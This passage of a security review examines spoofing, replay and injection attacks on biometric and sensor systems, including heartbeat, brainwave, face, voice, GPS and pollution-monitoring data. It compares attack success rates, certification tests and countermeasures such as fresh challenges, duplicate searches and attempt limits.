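If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of success within ten attempts corresponds to 6.7% per attempt. One of the ECG systems had an equal error rate of 8% on hospital patients. On the same assumption, a stranger using their own heartbeat would get into that system within ten attempts 57% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a stranger's attempts all come from the same heart and so are not independent. Krish and colleagues compare the forgeries with the owner's genuine signal and with the systems' single-attempt error rates,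 but neither comparison measures how much more often a forgery succeeds within ten attempts than a stranger's own heartbeat would.

The study shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to security. Two of the ECG systems had similar error rates on genuine data but accepted forgeries at very different rates.

BioForge used no information about the systems it attacked and did not adjust its forgeries after a rejection, so an attacker who did these things might succeed more often. Krish and colleagues suggest training login systems on synthetic signals, adding a liveness test, removing the pulse from published videos, and combining the heartbeat with evidence that doesn't come from the heart. They doubt that detecting synthetic signals will work for long, since later generators may evade detection.

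### Brainwave logins that answer only yes or no

Of these studies, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* comes closest to a full adaptive test. The attacker has an EEG recording from someone other than the target, submits altered versions of it, and learns only whether the system accepts each one. The attacker chooses among eight families of alteration, including added noise, changes to particular frequencies, and blends of two recordings, using a multi-armed bandit. This search method favours families that have done well so far but occasionally returns to neglected ones. Acceptance counts for 70% of each attempt's score and keeping the alteration small for 30%. The search made 1,000 attempts on each recording session.

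The researchers tested it on six public datasets recorded under three conditions, with the login's threshold set to reject about 10% of genuine attempts.

| Recording condition | Other people's recordings, unmodified | After the search | Attacker lift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching rapidly flashed images or letters | 10–11% | 14–16% | +3 to +5 |
| Imagining hand movements | 0–7% | 0–5% | −2 to 0 |
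| Resting | 81–90% | 76–86% | −5 to −3 |

The attack raised acceptance only for flashed images. It lowered acceptance for resting recordings, because all eight families alter the recording and the attacker could not leave it unchanged. The last row would look like the attack's greatest success without the first column. A resting login is so permissive that, once the attacker had matched the signal's strength, it also accepted 46% of recordings made during a different task by people it had never enrolled.

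For resting logins, the system accepted most unmodified recordings but none with added noise. The only alterations it accepted were those that directly changed the relationships between electrodes. The researchers suggest checking for unusual patterns in those relationships, but did not build a detector to do this.

They also tried two generative attackers. One learned only from the login's responses, and the other trained an imitation of the login on enrolment data. For flashed images, the bandit beat both of them against a simple login that compares each recording with an average of the owner's, but against a login based on a support vector machine it succeeded only 1% of the time, compared with 19% to 20% for the generators. Testing with the bandit alone would have made this second login look nearly secure.

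An average success rate can also hide large differences in risk between people. In one of the flashed-image datasets, the generators succeeded 19% of the time on average, but their success rate varied between people almost as much as is mathematically possible with that average. The attack therefore probably worked nearly every time on about three of the 15 people and hardly ever on the rest. Limiting attempts would do little to protect those few people once the attacker had a working forgery.

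A third kind of login, which models each feature separately, accepted almost no forgeries in the flashed-image tests. But it rejected 79% of genuine attempts in one dataset and 52% in the other, far more than the intended 10%, so it may seem resistant mostly because it is strict.

### Why this login cannot notice a replay

The study did not test a replay of the target's own recording, but the mathematics of the login makes the result fairly predictable. The login reduces each stretch of EEG to a table of how strongly each pair of electrodes varies together:

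Cov = X·Xᵀ / (T − 1)

X contains one row for each electrode and one column for each of T moments. The login calculates each entry of the table by multiplying two electrodes' values at each moment and adding up the products. If one electrode records 1, 2, −3 and another records 2, 0, −2, the sum is 2 + 0 + 6 = 8. Playing the recording backwards gives 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. Any reordering of the moments gives the same table, provided every electrode's values are reordered in the same way.

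An old recording differs from a live one only in its timing relative to something happening now. This login discards that timing, so it could not detect a replay even if it showed the user new images every time and recorded exactly when each one appeared.

The researchers propose adding a challenge to each login, in which the screen shows a new random sequence of images that includes a few targets. About 300 to 600 milliseconds after a person notices a target, the brain produces a measurable response called the P300. The system would identify the person from the relationships between electrodes and separately check whether P300s followed the targets in that login's sequence.

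For example, 40 images shown at five per second take eight seconds, and three targets can appear among them in 9,880 ways. If the login allows each response to be off by one image, an old recording fits a new sequence at most about once in 370 attempts, and an attacker who tries ten times gets in less than 3% of the time. This assumes the login can recognise every response, which is optimistic for a signal as noisy as EEG, so a real system might need a much longer sequence.

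The researchers did not build this challenge or test attacks on it. They argue that one enrolled profile should work with new images because logins based on faces and on letters had nearly the same error rate. That evidence is indirect, since the two datasets came from different people and each login used the same kind of image for enrolment and testing. An attacker with many recorded responses might also rearrange them to fit the new sequence, and the identity check would not detect this because it ignores order. The researchers regard generating a convincing personal response to an unseen sequence as unsolved.

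An attacker may find it easier to deliver a forged signal than to make one. Bagley and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers injected false signals into EEG equipment by radio. For electromagnetic attacks on a device's electronics, Bagley and colleagues recommend shielding and sensors that stop the device when they detect abnormal conditions. These measures address how a false signal enters the device, and leave open whether a later check would recognise it.

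### Limiting attempts and hiding scores

If an attacker can get past a login more than half the time within ten attempts, the obvious response is to allow fewer. If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 50% of the time in ten attempts succeeds 19% of the time in three. However, a lower limit also locks the owner out more often. With a false-rejection rate of 10%, three failures in a row would happen once in 1,000 logins if they were independent, but a dry electrode or a racing heart can easily make all three attempts fail.

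A limit on attempts also restricts what an attacker can learn. The bandit algorithm in the EEG study needed dozens of attempts to settle on a family of alterations. With a limit of ten, it could try each of the eight families once and have two attempts left.

An attacker can get around a limit on attempts in two ways. The first is to learn on a device they own, as Eberz and colleagues did with the app, and use the limited attempts only for a finished forgery. How well this works depends on whether what the attacker learns from one person applies to another. In their experiments, a conversion based on a single person succeeded 4.4% of the time on someone else, while one based on the whole training group succeeded 26% of the time. The second way is to spread the attempts over many victims. With leaked pulse data from 1,000 people and a success rate of 6.7%, one attempt on each account would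 open about 67 of them without triggering a lockout.

Designers can also withhold the similarity score, which indicates how close a rejected signal came to acceptance. With a score, an attacker can make a small change, keep it if the score rises, and repeat. Earlier attacks on EEG logins used this method, known as hill climbing. A plain yes or no carries much less information. If the system accepts a share p of an attacker's forgeries, each answer contains on average

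H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is a full bit when p is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%, so ten answers then contain less than one bit in total. In one of the imagined-movement datasets, the bandit found no alteration that the login accepted. Its preferences there reflected only the size of the alterations, which the attacker could have measured without contacting the login at all.

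Withholding scores therefore helps most where the system is already hard to fool. The permissive resting logins gave plenty of information through acceptances alone.

A monitor that runs all day can't limit an attacker's attempts, because every window of data is an attempt. But it doesn't have to report its results immediately. An insurer could examine exercise data once a month and not reveal which days looked suspicious. A hospital has less freedom to wait, because an alert that arrives a month late is useless to the patient.

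### What it costs to pass several checks

If false data have exactly the same distribution as genuine data, the total variation limit rules out any test that beats chance. But the attacker has to achieve that match, and how difficult this is depends on the design, so these studies do not show that an informed attacker can always win.

A second check makes an attack harder if it forces the attacker to control something more. In the simulated water plant, replaying one of three sensors hid 4% of the anomalous readings, replaying two hid 23%, and replaying all three hid all of them. The equivalent step in a hospital is to monitor two heart signals instead of one. A second sensor helps only if the detector compares it with the first, and general-purpose detectors did no better than chance against a coordinated replay of ECG and PPG.

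An ECG and a pulse wave can be checked against each other because the same heartbeat produces both. For the same reason, a model such as BioForge can generate one from the other. The two are therefore poor as separate proofs of identity, because an attacker who steals one may not need to steal the other.

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. Two independent checks that each flag 5% of genuine windows together flag 9.75%. To bring the total back to 5%, the designer has to set each to flag about 2.5%, and each check then misses more forgeries. Adding a check improves security only if it catches enough of the forgeries the others miss to make up for that loss.

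When a defence issues a fresh, secret random challenge, an attacker cannot prepare the whole forgery in advance, because part of it depends on the challenge. This defeats a plain recording, but an attacker who can read the challenge and model the response may still forge it in time, as the attackers who estimated watermarks did.

None of these studies attacked a system that combined a fresh challenge, a search for duplicates and a limit on attempts. The high success rates come mainly from attacks on systems that checked only whether a signal looked normal or resembled its owner's. They are good evidence against relying on those two checks alone.

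These obstacles also hinder some attackers more than others. Someone trying to get past another person's brainwave login could face all three and have only a few attempts. An insurance customer who fakes exercise with an ECG sensor faces only the search for duplicates, with no lockouts or challenge, and might get past that too if they can synthesise new workouts that fit their own history.

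## Product tests and incidents in the field

Banks and other online services often ask new customers to scan their face with a phone camera. Software compares the face with an identity document and tries to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. Many companies sell these checks, and independent testers have examined them more closely than any commercial heart or brain sensor.

### Two ways to fool a camera

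In a presentation attack, someone holds a photograph, a screen or a mask up to the camera, which works correctly but records a false scene. In an injection attack, the false video enters the system after the camera, so the camera can be pointing at an empty room. The proposal for a planned ISO/IEC standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, describes injection as an attack that modifies the data flow.

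A camera that films a screen or a print may also pick up its edges, its reflections or the ripple pattern of the screen's pixels, and many detectors look for these traces. Injected video has none of them because it wasn't filmed from a screen or print. A product can therefore be good at spotting photographs and still accept an injected deepfake.

Injection is also easier to repeat. Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium, quoted in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, thinks injection is probably slightly harder to start with but scales in a way that presentation attacks do not. Someone has to make each mask and hold it up, while injection software that works once can keep opening accounts.

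### What the standards require

CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), better known as CEN/TS 18099, is the European method for testing products against injection attacks and dates from November 2024. The laboratory injects false data and checks that the product still accepts genuine users. The scope in the Swedish listing, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes presentation attacks, which have their own standard, and false images that the product rejects only for poor quality.

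The laboratory also does not evaluate cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, and this exclusion matters more for the defences described earlier. A pass under this specification is no evidence that a camera's picture signing works, although signing would be one of the strongest protections against injection in the phone. The first working draft from ISO/IEC contains chapters on metrics and on a method for rating attacks.

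The main US guidance is SP 800-63-4, from the standards agency NIST. According to iProov (2025), a company that sells face checks, the middle of the guidance's three assurance levels requires some remote identity checks to detect presentation attacks and analyse the media for signs of deepfakes. It also requires services that log people in by face to assess the integrity of the sensor and its device, in order to detect injection.

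A comment by FaceTec, another vendor, quotes a limit from the guidance's second draft that required systems to accept fewer than 15% of impostor attacks. That limit is loose, because at a 15% acceptance rate an attacker with five different fakes would get in 56% of the time if the results were independent.

Qualified trust service providers are companies that issue legally recognised electronic signatures. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that those in Europe have until the end of 2026 to complete tests covering presentation attacks, injection and face matching.

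### Error rates in government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security compares products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). In October 2026 it set out benchmarks for the second round, RIVR-2, which has harder datasets and a new track for deepfake detection. The department plans to name the products when it publishes results from the third round, according to *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026).

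The error rates below come from the 2025 round, which tested presentation attacks but not injection. It included six active products, which ask the user to perform an action such as turning their head, and twelve passive ones, which only analyse the picture. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive products met the department's limit for rejecting genuine users, but only one of those also met the limit for accepting attacks. Three of the active products met the limit for accepting attacks, and two met the limit for rejecting genuine users.

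The last column of the table applies the base-rate formula from the first section. It assumes that 1% of applicants are attackers.

| Product | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Share of rejected applicants who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive 9 (Paravision) | 1.7% | under 0.5% | at least 66% |
| Active 5 (Idemia Public Security) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 17% |
| Active 2 (anonymous) | 0% | about 6% | 14% |

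Paravision (2026) announced that its product had beaten the best active system in both security and user experience. But Active 2 accepted no attacks, so the security claim holds only if the "best" system must also meet the limit for genuine users.

Rejections of genuine users depend heavily on lighting and how the picture is taken. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive products on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. The vendors had tuned their products to reject 1% of genuine users. Seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone in office light with a member of staff helping, four did when an app took the picture automatically, and one did in near darkness.

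One product rejected nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone and 4% of those using a Samsung. For a typical product, the study's statistical model predicts a rejection rate of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The study did not measure how many attacks the products caught, so a product that accepted nearly everything could have looked robust.

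Strike's *DEFCON 34*, an account by one of the researchers behind a large study of bypasses, claims that vendors often loosen the threshold to avoid losing customers who are in dim rooms.

### What a certificate covers

Private laboratories usually publish only that a product has passed. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* describes testing at iBeta, a laboratory whose presentation-attack tests have become a de facto requirement. To pass, a product must accept none of the attacks, but it is often allowed to reject up to 15% of genuine users. Few banks would turn away that many genuine customers, so they may run the product at a looser threshold than the one used in the test.

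Certificates for detecting injection attacks are newer. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that a product from Idemia Public Security blocked every attack in an assessment by the laboratory BixeLab. A perfect score is stronger evidence when the attacks are more numerous and varied. If the attacks are independent, a product that accepts a share 3/n of them has about a 5% chance of blocking n in a row. A true acceptance rate of 3% is therefore still plausible after 100 blocked attacks, and a rate of 0.3% after 1,000. In practice the attacks are not independent, because a laboratory makes many of them with the same few tools, and blocking a thousand videos from one deepfake generator provides little evidence that the product would block videos from the next one.

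### Eight apps, five toolkits

In November 2026 Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo released a study of face checks on Android phones. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) reports that they tested eight banking and financial apps and five biometric toolkits, which are ready-made software that app developers buy and build in, and that at least one bypass worked against each. Strike's account of the same project, from a conference talk in August, lists seven apps, eight frameworks and four families of toolkit, so the researchers probably added or regrouped targets afterwards. The apps' owners had authorised the tests.

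The researchers used both presentation attacks and injection. They made a deepfake video from two public photographs of one researcher, and a checking system gave it a liveness score of 0.96 and a face-match score of 0.94. In the hardest case, the toolkit shut down their tools every nine seconds, and they went through more than seventy versions of their software. They eventually altered the video in a part of the phone that the toolkit couldn't inspect, and fed the toolkit false video for 90 seconds without being detected.

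A phone app can examine its own code and memory, but it has to rely on the phone for everything else, including the camera picture, so an attacker who owns the phone controls what the app relies on.

"At least one bypass" is a much harsher measure than an error rate. Suppose a product blocks each of 20 different methods with a probability of 95%, independently. The chance that it blocks all 20 is only

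0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

so nearly two thirds of such products would fall to something. A laboratory that ran one of the 20 methods would probably pass the same product. The seventy versions also matter, because a laboratory usually applies a planned set of attacks, while these researchers changed theirs until one worked.

The tested product and the deployed app can also have different settings. Strike reports that some of the toolkits offered deepfake detection as an option, and that it was switched off in the apps the researchers tested. A certificate for the full product would not apply to those apps. I don't see a contradiction between the certificates and the bypasses, but a customer would be wrong to read "blocked all attacks" as "no attack works".

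### Random colours on a face

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) contains a rare field test of a random physical probe. The researchers tried to get past ten age-verification providers used by adult websites in Europe, and succeeded against seven by replacing the camera image on phones they fully controlled.

Two of the other three used a random sequence of coloured flashes. The phone's screen lights the user's face, and the software looks for the same colours in the video. A prerecorded video shows the wrong colours or none, so the researchers could not reuse one. A provider that asked users to turn their head was not protected in the same way, apparently because it did not properly check that the face stayed consistent as the head turned.

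The flashes were less useful against altered live video. Face filters of the kind used on social media got past nine of the ten providers by at least one route, including both providers that used flashes. A filter changes a live picture, so the reflected colours probably remained in the video. The flashes can show that a face is in front of the screen now, but they can't confirm its apparent age.

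### Replayed speech

Someone can attack a voice login in a similar way by playing a recording of the owner through a loudspeaker. The replayed voice has passed through a room and a microphone twice, and the loudspeaker has distorted it, so a detector can look for these effects.

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which research teams test detectors of spoofed speech on the same data. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used computer-simulated rooms and playback equipment for both the training and the test data, and the best team reached an equal error rate of 0.39%. The next round, *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), tested detectors on replays recorded in real rooms, but teams could train only on the earlier, simulated data. The best equal error rate was 24.25%.

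Those two figures come from different systems. The organisers also ran the same two simple designs in both rounds, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Detector | Simulated replays, 2019 | Real replays, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.39% | 24.25% |
| First simple design | 11.0% | 38.1% |
| Second simple design | 13.5% | 39.5% |

A neural network that the ASVspoof organisers added in 2021 had an equal error rate of 48.6%, which is close to guessing. The detectors had learned the traces of simulated rooms, which differ from those of real rooms. Training on real replays would probably have helped, but a company can't collect recordings from every room and loudspeaker that an attacker might use. The next round, ASVspoof 5 in 2024, concentrated on synthetic speech and had no replay track.

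I would expect a similar drop for the body-signal detectors that trained and tested on the same kinds of attack.

### Stuxnet's 21 seconds

The best-known replay of sensor data outside a laboratory took place at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses the code of Stuxnet, the malware responsible. One version infected the controllers of the system that protects the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop to the operators' screens and the controller's own safety program while it closed valves and let the pressure rise.

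In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, found the Stuxnet malware while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. Nobody had found it by looking at the sensor readings. Researchers later read the code and discovered that the malware played back recorded readings.

Duplicate rejection would have been well suited to this attack because the loop completed a repeat every 21 seconds. A program that stored the raw readings and searched for exact copies could have raised an alarm within about a minute, as long as the readings were precise enough to show fluctuations.

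The program would also have needed to run somewhere the malware did not control. Stuxnet ran inside the controller, so it could have switched off a check that ran there or read a watermark generated there. A residual test would probably have missed the replayed loop, except at the joins, and a noise fingerprint check would have accepted the recording because it contained the real sensors' noise. A separate pressure gauge with its own wiring and display would have shown the true pressure.

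### Rebroadcast satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from differences in the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. A repeater picks up these signals with one aerial and rebroadcasts them from another. It delays them all equally, so a receiver that locks on to the repeater calculates the position of the repeater's receiving aerial and a time slightly behind the true time. Engineers call deliberate rebroadcasting meaconing.

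Accidents show that replayed GPS signals can mislead receivers. In 2010, a hangar at Hannover airport had a GPS repeater, which lets mechanics test receivers indoors. Its signal disturbed the navigation of aircraft outside. Pilots reported the faults, and investigators traced them to the repeater. A coherence test could catch this kind of deception, because an aircraft's motion sensors would not register the sudden jump in position. Two receivers far apart on the same aircraft would also calculate the same position, even though they are in different places.

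Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate the data they broadcast. This service, called OSNMA, became operational in July 2025 and works as follows.

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data, such as its orbit and the time, with short authentication tags.
2. About 30 seconds later, it publishes the key that produced the tags.
3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain of keys whose starting point carries Galileo's digital signature.
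4. It then uses the key to check the tags.

Once a key is public, anyone can use it to forge tags. The receiver therefore needs its own clock, accurate to within about 30 seconds, to reject tags that arrive after their key.

This stops an attacker who invents orbits or times and, if the receiver's clock is right, one who replays a recording from last week. Such a check would have helped at a navigation conference in Portland, Oregon, in 2017, where phones placed themselves in France in January 2014. The signals came from a simulator at an exhibitor's stand, and the wrong date revealed that they were fake.

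OSNMA does not stop a live rebroadcast, because the tags are genuine and the delay is millions of times smaller than the clock tolerance. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a repeater near the receiver delays the signal by a few microseconds at most. A more skilled attacker could read each genuine bit as it arrives and resend it with altered timing to choose the false position. To detect these attacks, a receiver has to examine the signal's timing, strength or direction, or compare the result with another sensor.

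### Pollution records

People who falsify pollution data usually have permission to be near the equipment, as a dishonest wearer does. In the Chinese city of Linfen, officials had people block the inlets of six state-run air monitors and spray water around them. The environment ministry counted more than a hundred such acts in the year to March 2018, of which 53 seriously distorted the data. A court convicted 16 people. The monitors correctly measured the cleaned air at their inlets, so neither a signature nor a noise fingerprint would have revealed the tampering. Comparing the six monitors with each other would also have been a weak check, because the group tampered with all of them.

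Independent measurements are harder to tamper with. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (2018), Karplus, Zhang and Almond compared SO2 readings from sensors in power-station chimneys with satellite measurements. After China tightened its limits, the chimney sensors showed large falls in the regions with the strictest new rules, but the satellite data did not confirm them. This very large-scale coherence test can't identify which plants cheated or rule out an innocent explanation such as poorly calibrated sensors.

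A distribution check has also exposed suspicious records. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) examined daily pollution figures that Chinese cities reported between 2001 and 2010. A day counted towards a city's target if its pollution index was at most 100. About half of the cities reported suspiciously many days just below that limit and too few just above it. Normal variation in weather and traffic would not produce such a gap. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reading would not produce one either, so this check would miss that kind of forgery.

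Repeated values exposed falsified records in Kentucky. In 2010 environmental groups found that water-pollution reports filed with the state by coal-mining companies contained sets of results that were identical from one period to the next except for the dates. In 2014 they found the same pattern in later reports from one of the companies, Frasure Creek Mining. The data were tables of laboratory results, not a continuous sensor stream, but the method was a duplicate search done by hand. The regulator had the same reports but had not compared them. Repeated values don't show whether someone copied the numbers deliberately or by mistake.

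### No known attack on a heart or brain signal

There appears to be no public report of anyone feeding a false heart or brain signal to an AI system outside a test. The unlocked ECG wristband and the altered hospital monitor were both research demonstrations, and the US regulator knew of no incident involving the patient monitors with a backdoor.

The closest cases involve motion sensors. Online shops in China have sold motorised cradles that rock a phone to run up its step count, and some buyers reportedly wanted the steps for insurance rewards. Comparing the step count with the user's pulse would probably expose a cradle, since the phone would record thousands of steps with no change in heart rate.

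The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no attack has yet caused a large, obvious disaster. It is weak evidence about quiet ones. Suppose each attack has a probability r of being both discovered and made public. The largest number of attacks that would still leave a 5% chance of hearing about none is roughly

N = 3 / r

If half of all attacks became public, a lack of public reports would suggest that no more than about five had occurred, but if only one in a hundred became public, there could have been 300.

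I think r is low for body signals. A replayed heartbeat looks normal, so nobody has a reason to investigate it. When a false signal does cause trouble, staff are likely to blame a loose electrode, and many monitors keep too little raw data for anyone to check later. An insurer that catches a customer cheating may cancel the discount without publishing anything. Stuxnet's playback of sensor data was discovered only because its malware also disturbed ordinary computers. Strapping a tracker to a fitter friend involves no malware, so it can't be discovered that way.

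Low demand may also partly explain the lack of reported incidents. Criminals can make money from fake bank accounts today, and Strike reports prices of $10,000 to $30,000 a month for tools that get past face checks. Few people could yet earn that much from fake heartbeat data. That could change if insurers, employers or courts start to tie more money to wearable data, and the past record would then be a poor guide to how often people try to fake it.
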